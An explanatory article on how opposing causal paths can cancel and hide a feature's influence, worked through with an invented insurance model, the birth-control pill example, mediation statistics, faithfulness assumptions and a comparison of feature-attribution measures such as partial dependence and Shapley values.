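# When opposing causal paths cancel: hidden dependence in measures of feature influence, and path-specific analysis

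## How can one feature push a model's output in two opposite directions?

A predictive model takes input variables, called features, and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a score. People who build or audit these models often want to know how much one feature influences the output, usually as a single number. That number can mislead when the feature raises the output along one causal path and lowers it along another. If the two effects are similar in size, they mostly cancel, and the output barely changes overall in response to the feature even though the model relies heavily on it. The same can happen to a component inside a neural network, such as a neuron that promotes an answer along one path and suppresses it along another.

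In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) retells an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes blood clots (thrombosis). Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill makes pregnancy rarer. So the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancies. A trial that only compared women on the pill with women off it could find little difference in clotting, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the pill has no effect on the blood.

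### Paths, mediators and effects

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others and never form a loop. In the pill example, arrows run from the pill to thrombosis, from the pill to pregnancy, and from pregnancy to thrombosis. Pregnancy is a mediator because the pill changes it and it changes the risk of thrombosis. A causal path is any route that follows the arrows forward from the feature to the output.

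The total effect of a feature is the change in the output when the feature changes and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change when the mediators are held fixed. The indirect effect is the part of the change that reaches the output through a mediator. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the diagram. The pill's direct effect on thrombosis surely passes through some blood chemistry, which a more detailed diagram would show as a mediator.

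Pearl notes that an experimenter can isolate the direct effect by holding the mediators fixed, which closes every path except the direct arrow. The indirect effect cannot be isolated this way, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. In a linear model, the indirect effect can still be calculated by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. In a non-linear model, it has to be defined using counterfactuals, the values that variables would have taken under a different input.

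### Multiply along a path, add across paths

In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term for everything the diagram leaves out. The weight on an arrow, called its path coefficient, is the change in the variable at the arrow's head when the variable at its tail rises by one unit and everything else stays constant. Pearl notes in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* that, because the model is linear, this change is the same whatever values the other variables take. He traces the method of reading such quantities off a diagram to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who published it in 1921.

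Suppose a feature X affects a mediator M with coefficient a, and M affects the output Y with coefficient b. One extra unit of X moves M by a units, and each of those moves Y by b, so the effect along this path is the product a·b. If X also has an arrow straight to Y with coefficient c, then:

total effect = c + a·b

The rule extends to any number of paths. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow from cause to outcome. The indirect effect is found by multiplying the coefficients along each of the other directed paths and adding up the products. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

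A path has a negative effect whenever an odd number of its coefficients are negative, so a single negative coefficient in an otherwise positive graph is enough to give two paths opposite effects. In a guide to mediation analysis, the psychologist David Kenny (2025) says that direct and indirect effects with different signs are usually called "inconsistent mediation", and he compares this to suppression, a related pattern in regression.

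### An invented insurance model

Suppose an insurer predicts each driver's yearly claim cost from age and mileage. (This is an invented example, with coefficients that keep the arithmetic short.) The model is:

f = 0.6·age + 0.7·mileage

Both features are standardised, meaning that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An age of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average age, and a prediction of 0 is the prediction for an average driver. Older drivers in this example drive less:

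mileage = −0.8·age + U

U stands for everything else that affects mileage, such as the length of a commute. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.36, and it is unrelated to age, so the variance of mileage is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

Age has two paths to the prediction. The direct effect is +0.60, the model's own coefficient on age. The indirect effect, through mileage, is −0.8 × 0.7 = −0.56. The total effect is 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04. Substituting the mileage equation into the model gives the same answer:

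f = 0.6·age + 0.7·(−0.8·age + U) = 0.04·age + 0.7·U

In this form, the variance of the predictions is 0.04² + 0.7² × 0.36 = 0.0016 + 0.1764 = 0.178, so their standard deviation is about 0.42. The correlation between age and the prediction is 0.04 / 0.42, or about 0.095, so age accounts for less than 1% of the variance of the predictions. An analyst who plotted predictions against age would see a nearly flat cloud of points, although age has almost as large a coefficient as mileage.

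The table follows one driver of average age whose U is 0.5. It shows what the model returns for four combinations of inputs.

| Inputs to the model | Age | Mileage | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver as observed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | |
| Older, same mileage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | +0.60 |
| Same age, an older driver's mileage | 0 | −0.3 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Older, with mileage responding | 1 | −0.3 | 0.39 | +0.04 |

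The direct and indirect changes add up exactly to the total because the model has no interaction term, which means mileage has the same effect on the prediction at every age.

### What it means for a model to depend on age

A model depends on age if the prediction changes when age changes and the other inputs stay fixed. This is the ordinary notion of a direct cause, and Pearl gives it as the qualitative definition of a controlled direct effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical account of how to explain neural networks in causal terms, uses the same test to decide where the arrows of a graph go. In both versions, it is enough that two values of the feature give different results at one setting of the other variables.

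The insurer's model passes the test easily. At any fixed mileage, changing age changes the prediction by 0.6 times the difference in age. A change of one standard deviation in age moves the prediction by 0.60, which is about 1.4 standard deviations of the predictions. When mileage responds to age, the same change moves the prediction by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The model depends on age even though people's mileage changes as they grow older. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) makes the general point that holding the other features fixed may be unrealistic if they depend causally on the one that varies. That is a good reason not to read 0.60 as a forecast of how a driver's premium will change over the years, but the claim that the model depends on age is about the function the insurer runs. Real drivers in the example also show this dependence. Among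 drivers with the same mileage, age still varies with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the older ones get higher predictions. The objection that fixed mileage is unrealistic would be stronger if U had no variance. Mileage would then be an exact function of age, the model would agree with f = 0.04·age on every actual driver, and only made-up inputs could distinguish the two formulas.

Conversely, a model's output can correlate with an input it does not depend on. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model with two binary inputs that returns the first and ignores the second. In their data the two inputs are always equal, so the ignored input predicts the output perfectly even though changing it has no effect on the output.

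### Association, intervention and editing an input

"How much does age matter to the prediction?" can mean at least three things. It can be about association, or how predictions for older and younger drivers differ in the data. It can be about an intervention in the world, or how a driver's prediction would change if the driver were older and drove accordingly. Or it can be about editing one model input, or how the prediction would change if we entered a different age but left the mileage the same.

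In the running example, the slope of the predictions on age is 0.04, the effect of ageing on a driver's prediction is also 0.04, and the effect of editing the age field is 0.60. The first two, association and intervention, are equal only because U is unrelated to age. Suppose instead that the insurer had recruited its older customers mostly in rural areas, where people drive further, so that the covariance between age and U was 0.3. The slope would then be 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, but both effects would stay the same.

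Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that much research on language models confuses questions of this kind. They use Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks associations below interventions, and interventions below counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims about the next. The insurer can treat a correlation of 0.095 as sound evidence about association, but it is very poor evidence about whether the model depends on age.

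Nobody can set a driver's age, so it may be unclear what "intervening on age" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the commonsense idea that manipulating a cause in the right way changes its effect, and it devotes a section to alleged causes that resist manipulation. In the insurance example, intervening on age means only calculating what the two equations give when age takes another value and U stays the same.

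Researchers also disagree about whether to call the effect of editing an input "causal". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among the features, classes most of these methods as associational. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the effect of changing a model's input "inherently association". Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output. For the edits themselves, most of the conflict disappears once the outcome is specified. Typing in a different age certainly causes the software to return a different number. Whether age makes real claims more expensive is a separate question, and Cheng and colleagues study the conditions under which the edit reveals a direct cause of the real outcome.

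A feature's direct effect in a model can have the opposite sign from its direct effect in the world. Loftus and colleagues simulate a world where parental income P raises school funding by 2P³, funding raises graduates' starting salaries one for one, and income also directly lowers salaries by P². Relative to an income of zero, the effects along the two paths cancel exactly at P = 0.5. When a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was trained to predict salary from income and funding, the direct effect of income on its predictions was positive, whereas the direct effect on salary in the simulated world was negative.

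### Paths in the world and paths in the model

In the insurance example, the path through mileage starts with a fact about drivers, which is that older people drive less. Only the last step, from mileage to prediction, belongs to the model, while the direct path from age lies wholly within it. Loftus and colleagues build this kind of mixed graph by taking a causal model of the features and adding the prediction as one more variable, with the trained model as its equation.

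The two parts of such a graph rest on different evidence. Anyone with access to the insurer's model can read off 0.6 and 0.7, or recover them by changing inputs, but the −0.8 has to come from data on drivers plus causal assumptions. If the true figure were −0.4, the indirect effect would be −0.28 and the total effect 0.32, with no change to the model. Estimating effects from data also risks what Pearl calls the mediation fallacy, which is comparing cases that happen to share a mediator's value as if someone had set the mediator to that value. If a hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, the comparison gives the wrong direct effect. An analyst who can set the model's inputs avoids this problem for the model's own arrows, but not for the arrow from age to mileage.

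Opposing paths can also lie entirely inside a model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying neural networks, treats a network's computation graph as a causal graph whose components mediate between input and output. For example, a small network might receive only age and pass it to two hidden units, one contributing +0.60·age to the prediction and the other −0.56·age. The arithmetic is the same as the insurer's, but editing the age field now changes both paths, so the prediction moves by only 0.04 per unit of age. To expose the two paths, an analyst has to intervene on the hidden units, for instance by holding one at its old value while age changes. If the negative unit contributed −0.60·age instead, the prediction would not depend on age in the sense defined above, although it would still depend on each unit.

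Researchers can measure and change a network's internal variables exactly, an advantage that Geiger and colleagues emphasise and that nobody has with weather or an economy. A single causal graph can also include both the world and the model, as in Geiger and colleagues' example of a classifier that reads restaurant reviews. In that graph, the quality of the food and the service shapes the text of a review, the text sets the activity of the neurons, and the neurons determine a predicted star rating. A path from food quality to the rating runs partly through what a diner chose to write and partly through the network, and there could be an opposing path in either part.

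## How often should near-cancellation be expected?

Psychologists and statisticians encountered opposing paths long before people began auditing machine-learning models. They called the pattern suppression, meaning that adding one variable to a regression makes another variable a better predictor than it was alone. *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called “Full” or “Complete” Mediation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites work on suppression from as early as 1941.

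A stock example concerns workers on an assembly line. Intelligent workers are better at catching errors, so they should make fewer of them. They also get bored more easily, and boredom leads to errors. To put invented numbers on this, let one extra unit of intelligence raise both error detection and boredom by 0.5. Let a unit of detection lower errors by 0.6 and a unit of boredom raise them by 0.6. The two path effects are then −0.30 and +0.30. If nothing else links detection and boredom, the coefficient on intelligence depends on what else the regression includes:

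| Other variables in the regression | Coefficient on intelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Boredom | −0.30 |
| Error detection | +0.30 |
| Both | 0 |

The first row shows zero because two opposing effects of 0.30 cancel. The last row shows zero because the regression blocks both paths and intelligence has no direct effect on errors in this example. An analyst who saw only those two rows would not detect either path.

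### The pill and the population that takes it

In Hesslow's example, suppose (again with invented numbers) that the pill itself causes 3 extra cases of thrombosis a year per 10,000 women, and that pregnancy causes 10 extra cases per 10,000 pregnant women. Suppose also that the pill cuts the share of women who become pregnant in a year from 35% to 5%. Preventing those pregnancies avoids 0.30 × 10 = 3 cases per 10,000 women, so the pill's total effect on thrombosis is zero.

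If women already use another reliable contraceptive and their chance of pregnancy is 5% with or without the pill, the pill prevents no pregnancies among them, and its total effect is 3 extra cases per 10,000. Whether the paths cancel depends on the population as well as the pill, so a null result in one group is poor evidence about another.

The case troubled philosophers who held that a cause raises the probability of its effect. If the paths cancel, the pill leaves the probability of thrombosis unchanged, even though causal paths connect the two. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* reviews a long debate over this case between Ellery Eells and Nancy Cartwright. Eells denied that the pill could be relevant to thrombosis in two ways within one population. Cartwright tried to find the two influences in different groups of women. Weinberger thinks the debate wrongly tied the existence of several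 paths to differences between individuals. The invented numbers above support his view, because the total effect is zero even if all the women are alike and both paths are open to each of them.

### A rule that stopped the analysis too early

For decades, many researchers would have stopped analyzing the pill example at the first step of a procedure that Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out in 1986 for showing that a feature affects an outcome through a mediator. That step required a statistically significant total effect, on the reasoning that without a total effect there is nothing to mediate. The procedure spread widely. In *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, Rucker, Preacher and colleagues found mediation tests in about 59% of the articles published in one leading journal from 2005 to 2009 and about 65% of those in another. Most of these tests followed Baron and Kenny's steps.

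The rule can fail when paths oppose each other, because the total effect, c + a·b, can be near zero even when neither c nor a·b is. By the late 1990s some methodologists, including Kenny, allowed researchers to skip the first test if they suspected suppression. That exception helps only researchers who already expect opposing paths. From 2009 onwards several critics argued for dropping the rule.

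Han and colleagues proved that the rule can reject real mediation and then simulated how often it does. They generated 10,000 datasets of 10 to 100 records each, with coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. Among the datasets in which the indirect effect was significant and the direct effect was not, the total-effect test failed in more than 40% at the usual significance levels. It failed more often when the estimated direct and indirect effects had opposite signs.

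Some of those failures occur without cancellation. Rucker and colleagues ran a simulation in which the paths never opposed each other. They set a and b to 0.4, varied the total effect from 0.2 to 0.6, and drew 5,000 samples for each combination of total effect and sample size. With a total effect of 0.2, made up of an indirect effect of 0.16 and a direct effect of 0.04, and 50 people per sample, 48% of the samples without a significant total effect still had a significant indirect one. The test of the total effect has less statistical power (a smaller chance of detecting a real effect) than the test of the indirect effect. *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* reports the same imbalance in models with no direct effect, where the total and indirect effects are identical. So a non-significant total effect beside a significant indirect one does not by itself show that paths oppose each other.

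The same caution applies to a 2020 US health survey, in which Han and colleagues found that people with more caregiving duties reported more psychological distress, and that distressed people smoked more. Among 3,267 respondents, the indirect effect was +0.0165 and the estimated direct effect was −0.0167, with both variables on a scale from 0 to 1. The total effect was almost exactly zero (p = 0.9997), so anyone following the old rule would have stopped there and missed the path through distress. But the direct effect had a p-value of 0.64, which implies a standard error of about 0.036, twice the size of the estimate. The true direct effect could easily be zero or positive, so the survey is only weak evidence that two real effects cancel, though it is still good evidence against the rule.

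### How many records a small total effect needs

In the insurance example, age has a direct effect of 0.60 on the predicted claim cost and a correlation of only 0.095 with it. The usual formula for the sample that a correlation test needs, at the 5% level and with 80% power, is

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

where z is Fisher's transformation of the correlation, here 0.0953. The answer is about 870 records. With 200 records the test would detect the correlation only about 27% of the time, so roughly three analysts in four would conclude that age made no detectable difference.

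Real claims are noisier than predictions. If claims equal the insurer's prediction plus random noise with a variance of 1, the correlation between age and claims falls to 0.037, and detecting it takes about 5,800 records. Detecting age's direct effect, in a regression that also includes mileage, takes about 70. Enough data will eventually reveal a small total effect, but if the coefficient on age were 0.56 instead of 0.60, the total effect would be exactly zero and no sample would be large enough to reveal the dependence this way.

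### Faithfulness, the assumption that rules cancellation out

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the causal graph from data. Many of them look for pairs of variables that are independent, or that become independent once other variables are held constant, and conclude that no arrow joins them. This works only if the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, an assumption called faithfulness. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums it up as "no causation without correlation".

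Exact cancellation violates the faithfulness assumption. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) shows this by substitution, as in the insurance example. When the paths cancel exactly, X drops out of the equation for Y, so X and Y are independent even though two causal paths connect them.

If the paths cancelled exactly, the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, would produce the wrong causal graph from the insurer's data. Age and claims would be uncorrelated, so the algorithm would remove the edge between them. Because both would still correlate with mileage, it would then treat mileage as their common effect, which would wrongly imply that a driver's claims affect how far the driver travels.

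Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that the difficulty disappears when the causal order of the variables is already known. Each arrow can then be checked with a single test that holds constant the other variables that come before the arrow's target. An auditor of a predictive model knows part of this order, since the prediction always comes after the inputs.

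### Why exact cancellation has probability zero

The standard defence of faithfulness is geometric. Exact cancellation requires c = −a·b. If each combination of a, b and c is a point in a cube, the combinations that satisfy this equation form a curved surface. A surface has no volume, so a random draw from a continuous distribution over the cube has probability zero of landing on it.

The argument extends beyond three variables. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, trace it to a 1993 theorem by Peter Spirtes and colleagues for linear models with normally distributed noise, and to a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek for discrete variables. They prove similar results for much wider classes of model. They also show that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small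 enough change.

These results depend on how the coefficients arise. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three causal frameworks, notes that "sample uniformly" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which parameters to sample. It also gives an example in which every distribution in the set being sampled satisfies certain independences, and almost every draw is unfaithful to every possible graph. The theorems therefore rule out exact cancellation as a coincidence, but they don't apply when a process systematically produces it.

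### Near-cancellation is much more common

For most purposes, a total effect of 0.001 is as misleading as one of zero, and near-cancellation has a nonzero probability. Suppose a, b and c are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 2.6% of cases, the two paths have opposite signs and the smaller effect offsets at least 90% of the larger, as in the insurance example. In about 16%, it offsets at least half. If a model had 40 features, each with its own mediator and its own independent draw, the chance of at least one 90% cancellation would be about two in three.

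Heavy cancellation becomes normal as the number of paths grows. If a feature has 100 paths to the output, each with an effect of size 1 and a random sign, the absolute effects add up to 100, but the total effect is typically only about 10, because its typical size grows with the square root of the number of paths. About 90% of the influence therefore cancels without any coincidence. This assumes that the signs are independent, which can't be taken for granted in a designed or trained system.

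Statisticians have studied near-cancellation through a stricter assumption called strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation, including those with other variables held constant, to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value unless the graph implies that it is zero. The threshold is needed because sampling error makes a very small correlation indistinguishable from zero in a finite dataset.

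Uhler and colleagues measured how often strong faithfulness fails in random graphs with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, using 10,000 graphs for each setting. With 10 variables and an average of only two neighbours per variable, it failed in nearly 100% of graphs for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001.

Those shares are much higher than 2.6% because they include every graph in which any one of many correlations is too small. Uhler and colleagues list six quantities that must not be close to zero in a three-variable graph shaped like the insurance example. Three are single coefficients, which are close to zero when an arrow is weak. Another two concern the mediator's associations with the other variables. Only the last, c + a·b, measures whether the two causal paths from the feature to the output cancel.

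Comparing graphs of different shapes gives better evidence about the role of multiple paths. Uhler and colleagues derived minimum failure rates for several shapes. For 10 variables and λ = 0.01, the minimum is 9% for a tree, in which only one route joins any two variables, 37% for a single loop (ignoring the direction of the arrows), and above 99.9% when one variable feeds eight others that all feed a tenth. They also repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero. This greatly reduced the failures in trees but made hardly any difference in the graphs with eight parallel routes, where terms can cancel even if each is large.

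Later work separates weak arrows from cancellation more clearly. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) presents a test kit for causal discovery methods on time series. One setting moves two paths step by step towards full cancellation, and another shrinks all the effects. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proposes a condition that allows cancellation and, in linear models, requires only that no single arrow be too weak. The share of coefficient choices that violate this condition grows at most in proportion to λ times the number of arrows. However, researchers must be able to intervene on several variables at once, for example by fixing the mediator while they change the feature.

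Without interventions, some of the uncertainty may never go away. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, studies intervals that must remain valid even if the data do not determine the graph. In one case, a variable could be either a mediator or a common cause. In the insurance example, the total effect of age is 0.04 if age affects mileage, but it would be 0.60 if mileage somehow affected age. An interval that must cover both possibilities has to stretch from 0.04 to 0.60, however many records the analyst collects. Common sense settles the direction for age and mileage, but it would not for exercise and body weight. Zhao proves that one weak arrow can create this problem if the direction of another arrow depends on it. The valid interval is then longer than that of an analyst who knows the graph, by a factor that grows at least as fast as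 the square root of the sample size. Many other weak arrows lengthen the interval little or not at all. These bounds concern weak arrows, because Zhao's assumptions already limit how closely the effects within any triangle of variables can cancel.

### Systems that cancel on purpose

Near-cancellation is expected in a regulated system. Boeken and colleagues give the example of an open window that lets in cold air and also causes the thermostat to turn up the heating. If the heating exactly offsets the cold air, opening the window has no net effect on the room's temperature.

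Kennaway simulated the simplest version of such a controller. The controlled quantity is P = O + D, where O is the controller's output and D is a disturbance, such as the weather. The controller changes O at a rate proportional to the gap between P and its target. If D rises by 1, P at first rises by 1, and the controller then lowers O until P is back on target. Over a simulated 1,000 seconds, the correlation between D and P was 0.043, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between D and O was −0.999, although D affects O only through P.

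The correlation of 0.043 did not depend on specially chosen coefficients. With the target fixed at zero, it equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, so a better controller makes it smaller. Kennaway argues that control systems are therefore exceptions to faithfulness that persist under small changes in the parameters. Not every near-zero correlation in the simulation comes from opposing effects, however. O and P had a correlation of 0.002 because P sets the rate at which O changes, and a bounded quantity is generally uncorrelated with its own rate of change.

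Mazaheri and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in cells. Gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B, which stabilises C when something suppresses A. They consider such cancellation "very likely" in practice, because evolution and engineering both favour stable systems, but they do not estimate how common it is among genes. In their simulations on random graphs of 10 variables and about 25 arrows, with cancelling paths built in, two standard methods that assume faithfulness made roughly 15 to 19 errors per graph, while a method based on interventions recovered most of the structure.

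A model's training can also include the regulator, as when an insurer requires predictions to have no correlation with age. For a formula c·age + b·mileage, this means c − 0.8·b = 0. The most accurate formula that meets the requirement is 0.56·age + 0.7·mileage, in which the direct effect of +0.56 and the indirect effect of −0.56 cancel exactly. The model still uses age. Its coefficient on age has only fallen from 0.60 to 0.56, and the age term now offsets the information about age that mileage carries.

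### What nobody has counted in trained models

None of these results gives a rate of near-cancellation for real predictive models. The 2.6% figure and Uhler and colleagues' shares both assume independent, uniform coefficients, whereas training sets a model's coefficients jointly to fit data with related features. Regulated systems show that cancellation can be systematic, but they don't show what fraction of models are trained on data from such systems or under a constraint like the insurer's.

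Training could make near-cancellation more or less common. A model that fits a regulated system well will reproduce its opposing effects. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, also tends to create opposing paths from noise. When two features have a correlation of −0.8, the errors in their estimated coefficients have a correlation of +0.8. If neither age nor mileage had any real effect on claims, the fitted coefficients would still share a sign about 80% of the time. In those cases, the direct and indirect effects of age would have opposite signs, because older drivers drive less. Penalties on large coefficients, which are common in practice, counteract this tendency.

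Measuring how often near-cancellation occurs would require a causal graph of the features for each model, and few deployed models come with one. Researchers can trace the paths inside a neural network without such a graph, and they have found components that cancel in some trained networks, but these case studies do not show how often the effects of input features cancel.

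## Which measures of feature influence hide the cancellation?

An analyst explaining a single model needs to know whether their measure would reveal near-cancellation, not how common near-cancellation is. The insurance example allows an exact answer because the standard measures all reduce to short formulas. In it, f = 0.6·age + 0.7·mileage and mileage = −0.8·age + U, so age has a direct effect of +0.60 and an indirect effect of −0.56, which leave a total effect of 0.04. To keep the formulas exact, let age and U be normally distributed, so that the average age of drivers with mileage m is −0.8m.

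### Measures that let mileage change with age

Age's correlation with the prediction is only 0.095, while mileage's is 0.52. Ranking by correlation therefore makes mileage look more than five times as influential as age, although their coefficients in the model are similar in size (0.7 for mileage and 0.6 for age).

A more flexible measure of association would not reveal the cancellation. An M-plot shows the average prediction among people who share each value of a feature. For age, it is the straight line 0.04·age, whose slope equals the total effect. Age and the prediction are jointly normal in this example, so their correlation captures all the association between them.

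### Measures that hold mileage fixed

To draw a partial dependence plot, an analyst sets every driver's age to the same value, leaves mileage unchanged, and averages the predictions. The analyst then repeats this for other ages. Average mileage is zero, so the curve is 0.6·age, and its slope is the direct effect.

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's mean squared error when a feature's values are shuffled among the records. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* that, in an additive model, this increase is twice the variance of the feature's contribution. For age, that is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. Shuffling gives each driver someone else's age, which changes the prediction by 0.6 times the difference between two unrelated ages. That difference has a variance of 2, so 0.72 is also the mean squared change in the prediction.

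This score is about four times the variance of the predictions, 0.178. In the real data, the contributions of age and mileage mostly offset each other. Shuffling makes them independent, which raises the variance of the predictions to 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. A feature that is independent of the other inputs cannot score more than twice the variance of the predictions, so a score of four times the variance is a sign that something offsets age's contribution. But it does not reveal the causal structure, because the score would be the same if mileage somehow affected age or if a third factor affected both.

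Gregorutti and colleagues derive a formula that shows how large this inflation can be. If two standardised features each have a correlation of 0.2 with an outcome of variance 1, and are uncorrelated with each other, each has an importance of 0.08. If their correlation with each other is instead −0.8, each coefficient rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1, and each importance rises to 2.

Shuffling also creates combinations of age and mileage that real drivers almost never have. About one shuffled record in 220 has both age and mileage at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, compared with at most about one in a million real drivers in the example. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation measures mislead when features are correlated and the model is flexible. The insurer's formula is linear everywhere, so 0.72 describes it accurately. A random forest would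 have had almost no training data for such drivers, and its predictions for them could depend on chance details of how it was fitted.

Accumulated local effects, the method that *RHALE* (2023) extends, largely avoid this reliance on unrealistic drivers. For each age, the analyst takes only the drivers near that age, changes their age slightly, and averages the resulting changes in the model's prediction. The analyst then adds up these averages from one age to the next. In the insurance example the slope is again 0.60, which is the effect of the direct path.

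None of these results depends on the −0.8 that links mileage to age. If older drivers drove just as much as younger ones, nothing would offset the direct effect, but the partial dependence slope would still be 0.60 and the permutation importance would still be 0.72.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. The method starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. It then averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

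Take a driver with age x and mileage m. Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. There are two orders, so the Shapley value of age is:

½·[v(age) − v(nothing)] + ½·[v(both) − v(mileage)]

Here v(nothing) = 0, the average prediction, and v(both) = 0.6x + 0.7m. The versions of the method differ in how they fill in the unknown feature.

The **marginal** measure draws the unknown feature's value from the whole population, regardless of the known feature's value. Both features average zero, so v(age) = 0.6x and v(mileage) = 0.7m. Age receives ½·0.6x + ½·0.6x = 0.6x.

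The **conditional** version draws the unknown feature from drivers with the same value of the known one. Drivers of age x have an average mileage of −0.8x, so v(age) = 0.6x − 0.56x = 0.04x. Drivers with mileage m have an average age of −0.8m, so v(mileage) = 0.7m − 0.48m = 0.22m. The credit for age is ½·0.04x + ½·(0.6x + 0.48m) = 0.32x + 0.24m, which depends partly on mileage because mileage is evidence about age.

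**Symmetric causal Shapley values** (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020, *Causal Shapley Values*) fill in the unknown feature as if someone had set the known one by intervention. Setting age changes mileage, so v(age) is still 0.04x. Setting mileage does not change age, so v(mileage) = 0.7m. Age receives ½·0.04x + ½·0.6x = 0.32x.

**Causal, with age first.** An asymmetric version uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Age then receives v(age) − v(nothing) = 0.04x, and mileage receives the remaining 0.56x + 0.7m. This remainder equals 0.7·U, so mileage gets credit only for U, the part of mileage that age does not explain.

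For a driver with an age of 1 and a mileage of −0.3, the prediction is 0.39. The credit for age is 0.60, 0.25, 0.32 or 0.04, depending on the version, and the credit for mileage is 0.39 minus that amount.

The value of 0.32x is the average of age's total effect, 0.04x, and its direct effect, 0.60x. Age has its total effect when it enters first, because mileage then changes with it, and only its direct effect when it enters second, because mileage is already fixed. A reader who saw only 0.32x might take it for a single moderate effect.

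### Separating the direct part from the indirect part

Heskes and colleagues also split each causal Shapley value in two. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when the person's actual age replaces the unknown age and the distribution of mileage stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of mileage shifts in response to that age.

With age first, the direct part is 0.6x and the indirect part is 0.7 × (−0.8x) = −0.56x, which are the two path effects. With age second, the direct part is again 0.6x and the indirect part is zero. The symmetric version averages the two orders, so its direct part is 0.6x and its indirect part is −0.28x. This reveals the opposition but halves the indirect effect. Marginal values have no indirect part.

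The split into direct and indirect parts depends on the causal graph. If a common cause linked age and mileage and neither affected the other, setting age would not change mileage. The causal Shapley value of age would then be 0.6x, with no indirect part. Conditional values would stay at 0.32x + 0.24m, because they use only the data distribution.

Heskes and colleagues compared the versions on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They chose one day in October 2012 and one in December 2012, both about 13°C, with predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. The asymmetric values gave more weight to the season, and the symmetric causal values gave weight to both season and temperature. Because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, the researchers prefer an explanation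 that differs between the days. They base this preference on theories of how people explain events, and say that user studies are still needed.

The asymmetric version has a weakness when features interact. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. The symmetric methods divide the credit equally between the inputs. Under the asymmetric version, adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second moves all the credit to the second, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

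### The measures side by side

| Measure | Treatment of mileage | Result for age | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the prediction | Varies with age, as in the data | 0.095 | Both opposing effects |
| Total-effect slope | Responds to age | 0.04 | Both opposing effects |
| Partial dependence slope | Stays fixed | 0.60 | The offset through mileage |
| Mean squared change after shuffling age | Stays fixed | 0.72 | The offset, unless compared with the variance of the predictions |
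| Marginal Shapley value | Ignores age | 0.6x | The offset through mileage |
| Conditional Shapley value | Serves as evidence about age, and age about mileage | 0.32x + 0.24m | The size of each path effect |
| Symmetric causal Shapley value | Responds to age in one of the two orders | 0.32x | The opposition, unless split into 0.6x and −0.28x |
| Causal Shapley value, age first | Responds to age | 0.04x | Both opposing effects, unless split into 0.6x and −0.56x |

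Measures of association and of total effect hide the model's dependence on age. Measures that hold mileage fixed reveal it, but they do not show that another path offsets it. Reporting both the direct effect of 0.60 and the total effect of 0.04 reveals an offset of −0.56. With more than one mediator, finding which paths produce that offset requires a method that gives a separate value for each path.

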